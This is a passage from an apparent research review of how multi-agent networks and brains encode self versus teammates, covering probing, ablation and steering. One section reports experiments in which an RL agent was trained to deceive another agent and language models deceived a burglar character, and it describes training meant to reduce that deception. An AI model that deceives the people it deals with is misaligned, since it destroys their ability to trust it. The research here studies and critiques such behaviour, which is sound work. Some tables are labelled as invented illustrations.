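The network is the same in every row. In the last row, one of the two players always has the flag, so r_self is the agent's average minus the teammate's, and r_mate is the teammate's average minus the agent's. These are exact opposites, so the overlap would be −1 for any network whose two averages differ. As a team gets better at taking flags, its players carry them more often, so the usual definition could make their codes for self and other seem to overlap less during training even if the codes haven't changed.

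The solution is to sort moments into three classes ("I hold the flag", "my teammate holds it" and "nobody holds it") and use the third as the baseline for both vectors. The third class should include moments when the flag is lying on the ground away from its base. Otherwise, the part that the vectors share might represent only that the flag is missing from its base.

### Testing one player's probe on another

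Cross-decoding tests whether a probe trained on one player's status also works for another's. The researcher trains a probe to separate "I hold the flag" from "nobody holds it", then tests whether the same probe, without refitting, separates "my teammate holds it" from "nobody holds it".

In the two-unit network, a simple probe uses r_self as its weights, so its score is 3 times the first unit's activity plus the second unit's. The average score is 10 when the agent has the flag, 6 when its teammate does and 0 when nobody does. With little noise, the probe ranks the teammate's moments above the "nobody" moments almost every time, for an AUC close to 100%. A second probe with weights (1, −1) scores 2 for the agent and −2 for the teammate, so it can tell them apart perfectly. Good transfer and good separation are therefore compatible, and a researcher needs to test both:

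| AUC of the agent's probe on the teammate | AUC of a probe for agent against teammate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near 50% | One code for both players |
| High | High | A shared part, plus a part that says who |
| Near 50% | High | Separate codes |
| Well below 50% | High | A partly reversed code |

The third class also affects this test. If the researcher tests the first probe on "my teammate holds the flag" against all other moments, those include the agent's own flag-carrying moments, which have the highest scores of all. The AUC falls to 89% if each player has the flag in 10% of moments, and to 50% if each has it in a third of moments. An AUC of 50% looks like a complete failure to transfer.

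Low transfer can also come from the input. In Capture the Flag, a probe for the agent's own status may rely on units that relay the on-screen display, which don't help it decode the teammate's status. The network could still have a shared code that this probe doesn't use. Training a probe on the teammate's status and testing it on the agent's can reveal that code.

### Partial overlap in human and monkey brains

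*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applied similar measures to people playing a pursuit game. Each of the 21 players used a joystick to chase one or two fleeing prey, and some also had to avoid a predator. The researchers recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. About 29% of the neurons tracked the player's own position, 26% tracked the prey that the player eventually caught, and 19% tracked the other prey. Many neurons tracked more than one of these.

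Chericoni and colleagues found the ten directions that best captured the code for the player's own position, because a position has many possible values and a single response vector can't describe its code. They then measured how much of the variation in another code these directions captured, and divided that by the amount that the other code's own best ten directions captured. This ratio would be 0 for completely separate codes and 1 for fully aligned ones. It was 0.15 for the prey that the player caught, 0.12 for the other prey and 0.17 for the predator.

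Despite this low overlap, a classifier transferred between the codes. The researchers trained it on activity sorted by the player's own position to tell the left of the screen from the right. It was right 73% of the time for the prey that the player caught, but only 32% of the time for the other prey. Guessing would score 50%, so the second result suggests a partly reversed code, and swapping the classifier's answers would make it right 68% of the time. Low overlap and good transfer are compatible because a classifier needs only one direction that the codes share, while the overlap measure covers ten.

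The chase may explain some of the transfer. A player closing in on one prey is usually on the same side of the screen as that prey, and may be moving away from the other. A classifier that detected only the player's position would then do well on the prey being chased and worse than chance on the other. Scoring the classifier only when the player and the prey are on opposite sides would help rule this out.

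*Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2022) suggests why partial overlap might be useful. It found that the brain's codes for the values of left-hand and right-hand offers were different enough to keep the offers apart, but similar enough for one rule about value to work for both. The same reasoning could apply to players. An agent that has learned that a flag carrier is slow to escape could apply this to both itself and its teammate, provided it also knew which of them had the flag.

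In monkeys, researchers have mostly compared single neurons. Some are mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it (*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, 2025). Others respond mainly to one individual. Researchers who recorded 862 neurons in the medial frontal cortex found groups that were active only when the monkey's partner acted (RIKEN, *Distinguishing yourself from others*, 2011).

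Ninomiya, Noritake and colleagues (2020), in *A causal role for frontal cortico-cortical coordination in social action monitoring*, compared two brain areas while monkeys took turns with a partner to choose one of three buttons. A correct choice earned both of them water. The table shows how the neurons that responded around the time of the action divided up:

| Neuron responds | Ventral premotor cortex (277 neurons) | Medial prefrontal cortex (215 neurons) |
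|---|---|---|
| More to the monkey's own action | 33% | 22% |
| About equally to both | 38% | 32% |
| More to the partner's action | 29% | 47% |

Selectivity varied continuously from almost purely self to almost purely partner, so the categories have no sharp boundaries. When the researchers blocked the pathway from the first area to the second, the monkeys had trouble using what their partner had done, but not what they had done themselves.

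Experiments with rewards have the same problem as the flag example. *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology* describes a study in which a monkey chose whether juice went to itself, to another monkey or to neither. In the sulcus of the anterior cingulate cortex, most neurons signalled only that the monkey itself had received no juice, responding the same way whether the other monkey got it or nobody did. Without the "neither" condition, these neurons would have appeared to signal the other monkey's reward.

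Other neurons are more specific to self or other. In *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others' reward prediction error*, Noritake and Isoda (2025) found that distinct groups of neurons represent a monkey's own prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards, and those of another monkey. The neurons were further divided by whether outcomes were better or worse than expected.

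How much a neuron distinguishes individuals can also depend on the situation. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* reviews an experiment in which two monkeys reached for food on a table. Neurons in the parietal cortex responded mainly to the recorded monkey's own movements when neither monkey could reach the other's food, but to combinations of both monkeys' movements when both could reach the same food. Measuring overlap only in the first situation would have missed most of the code for the other monkey.

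### A network that tracks two agents without telling them apart

In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to track two agents moving around a square room. The networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards, and controlled neither agent. At each step, a network received both agents' directions and speeds and had to update its estimate of their positions. Each of the network's 512 output units had a preferred spot in the room, and the unit's correct output was the sum of its responses to the two agents.

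These two-agent networks differed from networks that Redman and colleagues trained to track one agent. Fewer of their units had the regular grid of preferred locations typical of single-agent networks, and more responded near the walls. Some units tracked one agent's position relative to the other's, and silencing these harmed performance more than silencing units of other types. A two-agent network could also track a single agent with an error below 10 cm, but a single-agent network had an error of about 1 metre when tracking two, nearly ten times that of a network trained on two agents.

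When the researchers mapped each unit's activity against the first agent's position and then against the second's, the two maps were nearly identical, so on average the network used the same code for both agents. Redman and colleagues don't find this surprising, because nothing in the training objective distinguished the agents. If the agents swap places, the sum at every output unit stays the same. The network's starting state also comes from this sum, which encodes the two occupied places but not which agent is in which.

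Fang and colleagues' maze network had separate units for the agent and its partner, but it also received their states separately and was trained on its predictions for each. Comparing these studies suggests that separate codes develop when the input or the objective treats the two individuals differently, and not simply because a network tracks both. An agent that plays a game has at least one such difference, because it controls only one of the players. Researchers could test this more directly by retraining Redman and colleagues' network with one agent labelled "self" and a separate target for each position, then measuring how much the overlap falls.

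### Reusing one's own policy to understand another player

A network can use all the same weights for two players and still represent them with different codes. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent uses its own policy to infer another player's goal. The idea comes from the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position.

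The agent's network f takes the state of the game s, the agent's own goal z_self and a guess at the other player's goal z_other, and gives the probability of each action:

- To act, the agent computes f(s_self, z_self, z_other).
- To model the other player, it computes f(s_other, z_other, z_self) with the same weights.

The second line swaps the goals and marks the other player's location as the agent's own. The agent then compares the predicted action with what the other player did, and adjusts its guess z_other to make that action more likely. It does this ten times per step without changing the weights. If the agent would turn left 80% of the time when looking for red coins and 30% of the time when looking for blue ones, a left turn by the other player shifts the guess towards red.

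Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three small grid games. In the cooperative coin game, each player has a target colour that the other can't see, and both receive the same reward:

R = (coins of my colour)² + (coins of your colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

The counts include coins that either player collected, so each player benefits from knowing the other's colour. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Three comparison agents collected equal numbers of both. Two of these had learned to predict their partner's next action correctly about half the time, but that was evidently not enough to help them choose the right coins.

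In a competitive game about collecting ingredients, agents with Self Other-Modeling won 75–80% of matches against agents that couldn't infer goals. Their advantage was smaller in a third game, where one player had to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. Across the games, the Self Other-Modeling agents correctly identified the other player's goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

The method depends on keeping the agent's own goal separate from the other player's, and each goal has its own place in the input. If the agent mixed them up, it would collect coins for the wrong player. Raileanu and colleagues didn't measure the overlap in the network's activity, but their design shows that a network can use the same weights for both players while keeping their roles distinct. The method also assumes that the other player would act as the agent would in its place. Raileanu and colleagues leave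 players with different actions or rewards to future work.

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) relaxes the requirement in earlier work that the agent already knows which objects are players. Kuhn and colleagues trained an agent to collect food in a grid world, then used its weights as the starting point for a system that watched another agent head for a corner while a decoy moved at random in the same grid. The system saw only the changing positions, not the other agent's actions, and training penalised it for moving far from its original weights. It learned to imitate the other agent, performing almost as well as that agent did. Kuhn and colleagues compared the system with a random walk and with the agent it watched, but not with a system that started from random weights, so it is unclear how much the first agent's experience helped.

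### Training a network to overlap more

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) proposes deliberately increasing the overlap to make AI systems less deceptive. It cites evidence that unusually altruistic people have more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's, and that people with psychopathic traits have less similar responses to their own pain and other people's. These are correlations in people, so the proposal needs separate evidence that increasing the overlap in a network changes its behaviour.

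Their reinforcement learning experiment has a blue agent, a red agent and two landmarks, one the goal and the other fake. Only the blue agent has information about which landmark is the goal, so the red agent follows the blue one and gets trapped if it reaches the fake landmark. The researchers trained a deceptive blue agent, which earned a reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark, and an honest one, which earned a reward only for approaching the goal.

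The overlap measure compares the activity of the blue agent's 128 hidden units in two conditions. In the "self" condition, the red agent is out of range. In the "other" condition, the observation is edited to place the red agent within range. The overlap is the negative of the mean squared difference between the two sets of activity, so its maximum is 0. The honest agent had a higher average overlap than the deceptive one, and with at least 500 episodes per random seed, this difference identified the deceptive agent every time.

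The researchers then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes, still with its deceptive reward, while adding this loss:

loss = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

MSE is the mean squared difference, A is the hidden activity and v is the agent's velocity. The first term increases the overlap. The second, which Carauleanu and colleagues call a capability term, keeps the agent's movements close to those of the original deceptive agent given the same observation. After this training, the blue agent led the red one towards the fake landmark less often and behaved more like the honest agent than the deceptive one.

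These results have a simpler explanation than a change in how the agent represents itself. The edit from "self" to "other" mainly changes the two inputs that give the red agent's relative position, so the measure captures how strongly the blue agent reacts to the red one. The deceptive agent has to react, because its trick works only when the red agent is following. The honest agent can head straight for the goal and ignore its follower. If the overlap were perfect, the hidden activity would be identical in both cases, and the blue agent would move the same way whether or not the red agent was there. That would prevent it from deceiving the red agent, but also from waiting for it or helping it. A useful control would be a third agent rewarded for guiding the red agent to the goal. If this helpful agent also had a low overlap, the measure would be detecting attention to others rather than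 deception.

A common objection to the proposal is that agents need to distinguish themselves from others to act. A Capture the Flag player should run home when it has the flag, but may do better to protect its teammate when the teammate has it. A player with identical codes for the two situations would have to do the same thing in both.

Carauleanu and colleagues reply that training can preserve the useful distinctions. In the game, the capability term is meant to do this. They liken it to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version during training on human feedback. But the term compares the agent only with the deceptive version of itself, so it doesn't favour helpful reactions to the red agent over harmful ones. The experiment also has no task in which the blue agent must respond to the red one for a good reason.

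Their evidence from language models is more direct. The researchers gave three models, with 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters, a scenario in which the model and a burglar called Bob both wanted to steal the same item, and asked which room the model would recommend to Bob. They counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with a cheap item. They then trained one layer of each model to respond similarly to paired prompts about recommending a room to "yourself" and to "Bob". Deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in the smallest model, from 100% to 9% in the next and from 100% to 3% in the largest. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

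To check whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob, the researchers described a situation in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked the model where Bob thought the object was. The two smaller models answered correctly every time, and the largest 95% of the time. The training therefore didn't erase the distinction between the model's beliefs and Bob's. This supports the reply to the objection, although a model could pass by finding in the prompt where Bob saw the object.

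The link between overlap and honesty is less certain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, deception fell sharply while the average overlap in one major type of layer stayed the same, though the researchers then measured the attention layers and found that overlap had increased there. In a new treasure-hunt scenario, the two larger models stopped deceiving entirely, but the smallest still deceived more than 99% of the time. The honest answer in the burglar test was also always the room with the expensive item, so the models may have learned to name that room whoever was asking. A test in which Bob wanted the cheap item would help show whether they had learned this habit or honesty. Kuhn and colleagues raise the more general concern that the method relies on correctly identifying which activity represents self and which represents other.

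## Testing whether the agent uses the distinction

A network can contain a readable signal about a teammate that has no effect on what the agent does. In the chasing game that Zhang and colleagues used for their work on mice and AI agents, each agent's hidden state h has 256 units, from which the network computes a score for each of four moves:

scores = Wh + b

The weight table W has four rows, and a change in h alters the scores only if it has a component along at least one of them. At least 252 of the 256 dimensions of h therefore have no immediate effect on the move, but a probe can read all 256.

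A signal in those dimensions may still affect later moves, because each hidden state feeds into the next, or it may serve a different output. In Capture the Flag, the FTW network computes both its actions and its estimate of future reward from the same internal signal. A capture is more likely when a teammate is carrying the flag, so tracking this helps the network predict reward. The reward estimate guides training but doesn't choose actions during a match. Training could therefore have produced the teammate neuron only because it improves that estimate.

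Jaderberg and colleagues report decoding results and saliency maps, but neither can show whether the agent uses the neuron's activity to choose its actions. The pixels that show a flag carrier could affect both the neuron and the actions without the neuron affecting the actions. In the "Ablation" section of their 2018 preprint, they compare agents trained without certain components, such as the slow part of the memory, but they don't silence any units in a trained agent.

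The researchers interfered with trained agents in one way, by discarding some of their successful tags. When this lowered tagging accuracy from 80% to 40%, the agents' win rate against Bot 3 fell from 100% to 90%. Similarly, disrupting a signal in an agent's hidden state and measuring the change in performance can show how much the agent depends on that signal.

### Removing a unit or a direction

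To ablate a single unit, a researcher fixes its activity at a constant value while the agent plays. Zero is a common choice, but if a unit normally varies between 0.6 and 0.9, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never occurs in play. A safer value is the unit's average when nobody holds the flag.

The same idea works for a direction. Let m be the average hidden state when nobody holds the flag, and let u be a vector of length 1 along the response vector for "my teammate holds the flag". The edited state is

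h′ = h − ((h − m) · u)u

This removes any difference from m along u and leaves everything at right angles to u alone. If the agent uses the signal, it should now treat a teammate with the flag more like a moment when nobody has it. Here are some invented results:

| Change to the network | Escorts or defends when teammate has the flag | Goes for the flag when nobody has it | Tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
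| None | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Teammate direction removed | 20% | 79% | 79% |
| Random directions removed | 68% | 78% | 80% |
| Network badly damaged | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Escorting and defending fall to 20% in two rows, but only one of those rows shows a specific effect. In the last row, the agent plays badly at everything, as it would if it were spinning on the spot or walking into walls.

The random control has to remove as much variance as the real ablation. In a network with 256 units, a random direction carries 1/256 of the total variance on average, or about 0.4%. If the teammate direction carries 5%, the researcher needs to remove about 13 random directions to match it.

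If removing the direction has no effect, other units may carry the same information. The researcher can check this by refitting the probe to the edited states.

### Adding or subtracting the teammate signal

Instead of removing a signal, a researcher can add it when it doesn't apply, which is called steering:

h′ = h + αr_mate

Here r_mate is the average hidden state when the teammate holds the flag, minus m. At α = 1, the edit shifts the hidden state by as much as a real flag-carrying teammate does on average. The researcher applies the edit when nobody has the flag and watches whether the agent escorts its teammate, defends its base or goes for the flag.

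The right prediction depends on the agent's habits. FTW agents, for example, defended their own base more often once they had mostly stopped following teammates, and learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. So the researcher has to record what the unedited agent does when its teammate really has the flag, then measure how far steering moves the agent towards that behaviour.

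Suppose the agent goes for the flag 80% of the time when nobody has it and 20% of the time when its teammate does. If adding r_mate when nobody has the flag lowers the 80% to 30%, steering has produced 50 of the 60 points between the two rates, or 83%. If a random vector of the same length lowers it only to 75%, the control has produced 5 of the 60 points, or 8%. Subtracting r_mate when the teammate has the flag should have the opposite effect, making the agent more likely to go where the flag used to be.

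A random vector may not be a strict enough control. The forum post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent in a maze with four arms, each containing a different object. Adding the same number to every unit in one layer of the agent's network completely redirected it, even though such an offset contains no pattern specific to any object. A teammate vector that raises overall activity could therefore change an agent's target without carrying any information about the teammate. If the entries of r_mate average 0.2, adding 0.2 to every unit would be a useful second control.

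An effect that appears only at a large α, such as α = 5, may also be misleading, because it may come from a hidden state unlike any the network has produced in play. To check, the researcher can measure the distance from each edited state to the nearest recorded one and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring recorded states.

### Swapping self and teammate

Removing or adding r_mate can change behaviour even if the agent never uses the distinction between itself and its teammate. In the two-unit network from the discussion of overlap, where r_self is (3, 1) and r_mate is (1, 3), adding r_mate also adds the shared part, (2, 2). That shared part might make the agent stop going for the flag.

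A swap changes only the part that distinguishes the players. Let d be a vector of length 1 along r_self − r_mate. The researcher reverses the hidden state along d:

h′ = h − 2((h − m) · d)d

With m at (0, 0), this swaps (3, 1) and (1, 3) and leaves (2, 2) unchanged. The exchange is exact only if r_self and r_mate have the same length. If they don't, the researcher can subtract one vector and add the other.

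If the agent uses the distinction, the swap should make it confuse its own situation with its teammate's. An agent that has the flag should stop running home and act as if its teammate had it. When the teammate has the flag, the agent should run home as if to score, even though it isn't carrying the flag. When nobody has the flag, its behaviour should hardly change. If it does change, or if the agent becomes slow and erratic in all three situations, the edit has probably done general damage. The control is to reverse a random direction, scaled to move the hidden state by the same distance.

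The on-screen display can interfere with this test. It still shows that the agent has the flag, so the network may restore the original code at the next step. Repeating the swap at every step helps, but the display may also influence the action without going through the edited units, so the researcher may have to edit the display as well.

### Disrupting activity shared between two agents

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on their agents, a "chaser" and an "explorer" in a 10-by-10 grid. The explorer's goal was to visit new tiles, and the chaser's was to block it by colliding with it. Each agent had its own network and could see the other only within a 7-by-7 area. The input listed the agent's own location and its partner's separately, so the network didn't have to work out which was which. The researchers trained ten pairs for 80 million steps each.

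They then looked for patterns that rose and fell together in the two networks. The method finds one direction in each network, w_A and w_B, that maximize the covariance between w_A · h_A and w_B · h_B. It then finds further pairs at right angles to the earlier ones. The researchers called a pair "shared" if its link was stronger than in copies of the data with one agent's activity shifted in time. They called whatever remained in each network its "unique" part.

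In mice, the shared part of neural activity made up about 30% of the variance in inhibitory neurons and about 5% in excitatory neurons. The AI agents did not develop shared activity when the researchers trained them without a reward for colliding and without sight of their partner. Showing these agents their partner afterwards still produced almost no shared dimensions, so common input alone doesn't explain the shared activity.

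To test whether the shared activity mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the chaser's top ten shared dimensions just before the network computed its action. Over 100 episodes of 100 steps, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away on average. All three changes were statistically significant, though the paper plots their sizes instead of stating them. As a control, they removed 25 random components that together carried about as much variance as the ten shared ones, and this caused no significant drop in social behaviour.

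The control makes general damage less likely but doesn't rule it out. All three measures would also get worse if the chaser moved around less. Counting the new tiles the edited chaser explored would show whether it could still navigate normally.

Even a perfectly specific effect would be weak evidence about the distinction between self and other, because activity shared between two networks is different from a code that one network uses for both self and other. Suppose one unit in the chaser's network tracks the chaser's position and another tracks the explorer's. If the explorer's network also tracks the explorer's position, that activity will match the chaser's second unit. The two networks then share activity, although the chaser has completely separate codes for itself and the explorer. Conversely, a Capture the Flag agent could use one unit for "someone on my team has the flag" while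 its teammate's network encodes nothing about flags. The agent's codes for self and teammate would then overlap completely, with no activity shared between the networks.

The ablation therefore supports the claim that the chaser uses activity linked to its partner, but it doesn't test what happens when the chaser confuses its partner with itself. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the activity in the four dimensions that determine the chaser's move reflected the explorer's behaviour, after accounting for the chaser's own. This share grew during training but shrank in non-social chasers, and chasers with a larger share achieved more collisions. These results also support the claim that the chaser uses partner-linked activity. They are better evidence than a probe on all 256 units because information in these four dimensions can directly affect the next move, but they are still correlational.

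### Ablating units for waiting and going ahead

The same laboratories came closer to testing the distinction between self and partner in a study of cooperation, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other, and gave both mice water when they succeeded.

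They gave AI agents a version of the task in an 8-by-8 grid with a barrier down the middle. Each agent had to reach its own port within two steps of its partner and then collect "water". The reward was

R = 4 × (correct trials) − 0.5 × (missed trials) − 0.1 × (other steps)

An agent that arrived early had to wait for its partner, because a trial counted as missed if an agent poked alone. The ports moved to new random places after each success, so the agents couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed route. Each agent received both players' coordinates. When the researchers deleted the partner's position from the input of trained agents, the number of correct trials fell substantially. The same deletion made no difference in a version of the task where each agent earned its reward alone.

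Jiang and colleagues identified two kinds of unit in the agents' networks. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was close to its port and its partner was far from its own port. "Proceed" units were most active when both were close. If the two players swapped distances, a proceed unit would respond in much the same way, but a hold unit would switch between active and inactive. Hold units therefore depend on which player is close and which is far, much like the distinguishing part of the flag code.

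The researchers ranked the units of each kind by how closely they matched the definition, then set between 1 and 40 of them to zero. Zero is a reasonable value here because these networks replace negative activity with zero, so a unit at zero is simply off. The two ablations had different effects:

| Units removed | Total pokes | Correct trials | Missed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
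| Proceed | 73% fewer | Fewer | No such increase |
| Random | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The result for hold units is what we would expect if the agent had lost its signal to wait. It still reached its port and poked at about the same rate, but more often without its partner. General damage can't easily explain this pattern. The result for proceed units is more ambiguous, because an agent that had trouble walking to its port would also poke less.

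Jiang and colleagues matched the random control for variance, but they chose its units from those with no significant link to the task. Such units may matter less for movement in general. A stricter control would remove units that track only the agent's own distance from its port.

Some of the units counted as hold units may track only the agent's own distance. The researchers defined hold units by their correlation with the difference between the two distances. If the two distances vary independently and by the same amount, a unit that tracks only the agent's distance has a correlation of 0.71 with the difference. A researcher can test whether a hold unit compares the two distances by keeping the agent's distance constant and checking whether the unit responds as the partner moves.

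Even so, this is the most direct evidence here for the last of the four claims, that an agent's actions depend on the difference between its codes for itself and for another player. It concerns distances to a port rather than a status such as holding a flag, and the comparison was easy to learn because the input contained separate coordinates.

In the mice, Jiang and colleagues could silence only a general population of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in social decisions. Silencing these neurons with light for one second before a joint poke lowered the success rate, but silencing them just after a poke didn't affect the following trials. This shows when the area matters, but not which of its signals the mice use.

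### Whether highly selective units matter more

Early evidence from image networks suggested that neurons with very clear signals, like the teammate neuron in Capture the Flag, are not especially important. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, then removed the unit and recorded how much the network's errors grew. Two of the researchers, Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, also worked on the Capture the Flag study.

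In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

However, an average over all classes can hide an effect on specific ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how much each class suffered when a unit was removed, and compared this with removing a random direction, obtained by rotating the whole set of units. Removing a unit tended to harm a few classes, and harmed them more than removing a random direction did. The two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy.

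The same could happen in a game. Suppose the teammate has the flag 10% of the time, and silencing the teammate neuron makes the agent choose badly half of that time. Only 5% of its choices would get worse, which might barely affect its win rate against weak opponents. The researcher would need to look at the agent's choices while the teammate has the flag.

Later results also disagree. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews studies in which removing units selective for edge orientation or language features did more damage than removing less selective units. It also notes that removing a unit selective for one class sometimes harms a different class, while accuracy on other classes can rise to compensate. A unit's clear response to one fact is therefore a poor guide to what the unit does for the network. Jiang and colleagues' hold and proceed units mattered much more than random ones,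 but the researchers removed up to 40 at a time and chose them for their link to a decision the task required.

*Selectivity considered harmful* also points out that ablating, or removing, units from a trained network can show whether it now relies on them, but not whether it needed to develop them. Even if silencing the teammate neuron ruined one agent's play, a second agent might learn to play equally well without such a neuron by encoding the same information across many units.

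Whether the agent uses the distinction may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons in image networks have their special role near the start of training. In Capture the Flag, a researcher could save copies of the agent at different stages of training and silence the teammate neuron, and the distributed code that preceded it, in each copy. This would show whether the agent came to rely on the neuron once it appeared.

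## Changing the training to find what drives the separation

Ablating a unit can show what a trained network relies on, but not why training produced that unit. To look for causes, researchers retrain agents with one condition changed, such as the variety of partners, and apply the same probe to the original and retrained agents. They need several training runs per condition, because random starting weights alone can make two networks differ. In the Capture the Flag comparison of population training with self-play, several conditions differed at once, so the comparison can't show which one caused a given effect.

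### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat map. The agents lose reward for collisions and for the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent, so they do best by taking one landmark each. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, plus the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. It doesn't observe the others' destinations, and its policy network has no memory, so any information about where a teammate is heading has to come from the current positions.

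The researchers recorded 4,000 games of 25 steps each. At every step, they used linear probes on one agent's hidden layers to predict which landmark each of the three agents would cover at the end. The probes were generally more accurate for the agent's own landmark than for its teammates', which is unsurprising because the hidden layers determine where the agent goes. For teammates, accuracy from the first hidden layer was 50–70%, or 55–80% in the extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose as the game went on, but it was better than chance even at the first step, perhaps because agents tend to head for the nearest landmark.

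Probes on the raw observation scored close to guessing, so Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the network makes the teammates' destinations more explicit. They don't report results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of this comes from training.

The 33% benchmark is also too low. As in the three-corridor game, a probe that read only the agent's own plan could rule out one option for each teammate and score 50%, equal to the lowest accuracy in the 2018 paper.

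With the standard training method, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of successful games, while agents 1 and 2 took landmarks 1 and 2 about three-quarters of the time. A probe could predict agent 3's destination by always outputting "landmark 3". The agents also had less need to track one another, because training had largely settled who went where. To weaken these habits, the researchers trained other agents, shuffling the order of the players for each game, and took their main probe results from these agents.

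They also paired single agents with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. In the run described above, agent 3's team covered all three landmarks in 78% of games when landmark 3 was free, but in only 2% when landmark 2 was free. The table shows the average success rates for four training methods:

| Training method | With partners from training | With scripted partners |
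|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 31% |
| Several policies for each position | 61% | 30% |
| One set of weights for all three agents | 33% | 38% |
| Shuffled order | 43% | 40% |

Using several policies per position exposed agents to more varied partners, but they still developed favourites and did no better with scripted partners. Shuffling raised success with scripted partners from 31% to 40%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the test treated 45 scores from only five training runs as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

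In this experiment, changing the training affected how well agents coped with unfamiliar partners, but whether it also affected how their networks encoded those partners remains unclear. Favourite landmarks inflate the standard agents' probe scores, so the two kinds of agent can't be compared fairly. A researcher could make the comparison fair by probing both kinds beside scripted partners whose landmarks change at random from game to game, because a probe that always gave the same answer would then score no better than guessing.

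### Overcooked partners of different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues did compare the hidden states of agents from different training conditions. In their Overcooked experiments, a partner's speed at each of the two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup, depends on how many steps it must wait between actions. The agent has an extra action that sets which task its partner works on. The researchers trained recurrent agents in three conditions:

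- **Full:** the partners vary, and the agent assigns their tasks.
- **Single partner:** the agent trains with one partner whose speeds never change.
- **No influence:** the partners vary, but the agent can't assign their tasks.

They then paired the agents with 46 different partners in five kitchens and used linear probes to read each partner's speeds from the hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the full condition and lowest without influence, even though the no-influence agents had trained with the whole range of partners and the single-partner agents had trained with only one.

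The likely reason is that a partner's speed matters more to an agent that can act on it. If the partner will serve soup whatever the agent does, the agent may do best to prepare ingredients whether the partner serves quickly or slowly. If the agent assigns the tasks and gives a slow server the serving job, the team serves fewer soups for as long as the assignment lasts. In the full condition, partners spent more time on the task they were faster at, which suggests that the agents used the information.

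In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced a partner fast at the first task with one fast at the second, halfway through a 600-step game. Soup production recovered after the swap, and the hidden states moved towards those typical of games with the new kind of partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues' random-data baseline doesn't show how much information an untrained network would pass on. The agents trained with a single partner give a rough idea, because they had no reason to learn to distinguish partners. Probes on these agents still beat the baseline, probably because a slow partner visibly acts less often.

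The comparison between conditions has other weaknesses. In the no-influence games, the partner changed tasks halfway through so that the agent could observe both speeds. Before the change, the agent's hidden state was based on direct evidence of only one. Agents that assign tasks well also produce games in which fast servers mostly serve, so the scene itself reveals more about the partner. Running all the networks on the same recordings would show how much of the gap comes from what they learned to encode. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

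Mon-Williams and colleagues also varied the agent's own speed. A faster agent learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy. This resembles the idea that moderately weak hiders learn the best features, but they noticed it while setting up the experiment and have no probe scores for it.

The study explains why a network might encode its partner's ability, but can't show whether it encodes its own ability differently. The agent's own speed was the same in every game of the main experiment, so there was no variation in it to decode. If both speeds varied independently, a decoder trained on one could be tested on the other.

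In a last experiment, "blind" agents observed only their own location, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from perfectly reliable to completely random in how they prepared ingredients. Agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

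Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they report only soup counts for this experiment, not probe results. An agent that had trained with erratic partners might instead have learned to do more of the work itself, whoever its partner was. The memoryless agents were also handicapped because a blind agent needs memory even to keep track of what it has already put in the pot. Probing the blind agents for their partner's reliability would help settle the question, as would checking whether they do more of the work when the partner is erratic.

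### Predicting partners and identifying opponents

Training can also push a network directly towards information about another player. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained Overcooked agents with varied partners in varied kitchens, and added an objective that rewards accurate predictions of the game's next state:

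prediction = p(next state | hidden state, agent's own action)

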